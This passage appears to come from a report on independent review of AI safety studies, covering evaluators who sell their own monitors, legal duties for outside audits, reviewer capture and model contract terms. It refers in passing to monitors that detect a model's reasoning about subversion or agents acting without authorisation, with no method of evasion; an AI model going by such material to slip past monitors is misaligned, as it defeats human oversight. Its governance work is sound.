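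Apollo has published several rules for such cases. It does not accept payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the team that evaluates it, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research. As published, these rules cover Apollo's ties to the company under review, but not cases in which Apollo reviews something that competes with its own product.

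Apollo has its own monitor, Watcher, and its OpenAI pilot covers whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. Apollo could therefore gain from a harsh report, or from a kind one if it hoped to sell Watcher to OpenAI. Apollo has separate teams for scheming and monitoring, but Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product".

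The simplest rule is that companies that sell monitors should not review monitors. OpenAI has an alternative reviewer in METR, which has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again. When only a seller has the necessary skill, it could design the attacks while an organisation without a product runs them and counts the results. The seller should name its product at the top of the report and should not share what it learns while working at the developer with its product team.

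Standards need similar care, because a seller that helps write one can favour the things its product does well, even if it never carries out a review. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims for evaluators to test when they assess a developer's monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's agents and that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation. Both seem sensible, but organisations with no monitor to sell should revise the list before anyone adopts it.

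### How to record disagreement

When a reviewer and a developer disagree, it is better for each to publish its own document than for both to settle on a vague sentence that hides the dispute from readers. After the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the outside reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge its reasons.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several evaluators and to encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues would also make the developer publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts, and report on its progress.

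Some disputes need a decision before publication. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI. For such disputes, a small company could instead name an outsider in the contract, such as a professor both sides trust, to decide them within a week.

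A short table is enough for a single study. Below are example entries for Emergence World. The objections come from the published documents, but the replies and outcomes are invented.

| Claim | Reviewer's objection | Developer's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified architectures "must" become a foundation | No world included one | The claim rests on published theorems and our own judgment | Developer labels the claim as its opinion |
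| The mixed world had 352 crimes | The paper's breakdown adds up to 237 | The breakdown covers fewer types of crime | Unresolved, so the report gives both totals |

### What the law requires

Several recent laws and codes mention outside review of AI. They mainly concern the companies that train the most powerful models.

| Law or code | Whom it covers | What it requires about outside review |
|---|---|---|
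| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers must publish their approach to using outside assessors, and report how far assessors were involved before releasing a model |
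| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no independent audit |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and make models with "systemic risk" | Independent external evaluation of those models, with exceptions |

The Illinois law has the strongest requirement. Under section 10(d), each of these companies must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with that section, for example by publishing a safety framework. The section does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's published experiments are sound.

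The EU code goes further by requiring "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the models themselves. But signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

None of these duties would apply to a small company that publishes a simulation using other companies' models, so none of them covers Emergence World. Even a large developer could publish a blog post about misbehaving agents and recommend its own product without having the study audited.

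California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, may eventually help smaller companies find a credible reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues explain that it lets the state designate independent verification organisations that can show their expertise, independence and methods. The law does not require anyone to hire one.

For now, the law most likely to affect a small seller is ordinary advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before making them. A company that advertised a gate as stopping 90% of violations would need evidence for that number. A claim that businesses need formal verification is probably too general for this rule to help much.

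### Objections to independent review

#### Cost

The DeepMind review took about four person-months, which a start-up might struggle to pay for. A review can also take a developer's employees away from other safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest having a single employee coordinate the reviewer's requests and using standard contracts, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each contract from scratch.

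A small company can also buy a smaller review. In a week or two, a competent engineer could recount a sample of runs, read the prompts and check whether the experiment tested the remedy. A company that can't afford even that can label its recommendation as an untested opinion. This costs nothing and removes much of the need for a review.

#### Secrecy

Embedded evaluators may see trade secrets by accident, and the developer may worry that they will find something embarrassing or illegal. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use. Developers can vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site and stop them from joining a competitor for a while afterwards. Clear rules on redaction and on what happens if a court demands information can reduce the legal risk.

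These protections can also weaken the review. An evaluator under constant supervision will have trouble getting honest answers from staff, so supervision should apply to sensitive systems but not to interviews. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for refusing to review a simulation. If the recommended gate's code is confidential, the reviewer can still test the gate without reading the code.

#### Scarce expertise

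Few people know how to look for scheming in a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that make such models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. People with this background may know where problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends or future employers at the company they are reviewing.

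Reviewers can divide the work so that only some of them need the rare skills. A statistician can check the analysis, and a security engineer with no interest in AI safety can judge whether an ordinary permission list would have worked as well as the recommended product. Charnock and colleagues also suggest having several evaluation organisations work together when one lacks the expertise. Sharing the work seems more promising than waiting for an expert with no connections to the industry.

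#### Reviewer capture

A reviewer can gradually adopt the interests of the companies it reviews, even if every contract looks fair. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is reviewing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would miss much of this, because its checks do not cover recent employment, pending job offers, family ties or donors' stakes in AI companies.

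Transluce's *Governance* states that the organisation founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its own OpenAI pilot. An organisation that helps write a standard and then reports under it has an interest in finding the standard adequate. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

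The personal and financial ties that Bak-Coleman describes show a risk of bias but don't show that anyone softened a report. Many of the gaps are easy to fix. A contract can ban job offers during a review and for a year afterwards, and a disclosure letter can cover relatives, past employers and donors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

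Future access is harder to secure, because a contract for this year's review can't easily guarantee next year's. The forum's answer is to have several evaluators at each company, which helps if they publish separately, but all of them may want to be invited back. The Gujarat experiment suggests a better approach, in which someone other than the company assigns the reviewers and other people recheck a sample of their work. Reviewers then have less reason to please the company, and a false report is riskier for them. No AI company has publicly agreed to let someone else choose its reviewers in this way.

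### Review terms for a study that recommends its author's product

A company and its reviewer could adapt these terms. The numbers are suggestions.

1. The reviewer will examine the finding and the recommendation, and report on each separately.
2. A university or journal will choose the reviewer by lot from at least five qualified candidates. The company may propose names, and the university or journal may add others.
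3. The company will pay the whole fee to that university or journal before the review starts. Nobody may reduce or withhold it because of the result.
4. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the recommended product or its competitors.
5. The reviewer will publish a letter describing all ties to the company, its investors and its staff over the past three years, including family ties. The reviewer will accept no job, grant or other paid work from the company until a year after the review.
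6. The company will provide the plan, prompts, code and logs of every run, including trial runs and unpublished ones. The reviewer may speak to any employee in private.
7. If the company refuses a request for access, the reviewer may publish the refusal and explain how it affected the review.
8. A second person, whom the university or journal also chooses, will recount 20 runs at random.
9. The company will have ten working days to correct factual errors and request the removal of trade secrets or personal data. It may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The reviewer will mark every removal and state whether it matters.
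10. The reviewer will publish the report within 60 days of finishing it, even if the company never publishes its study.
11. The company will publish a reply to each objection and list what it changed.
12. Wherever the company calls the study "independently reviewed", it will link to the report and state whether the reviewer tested the product.
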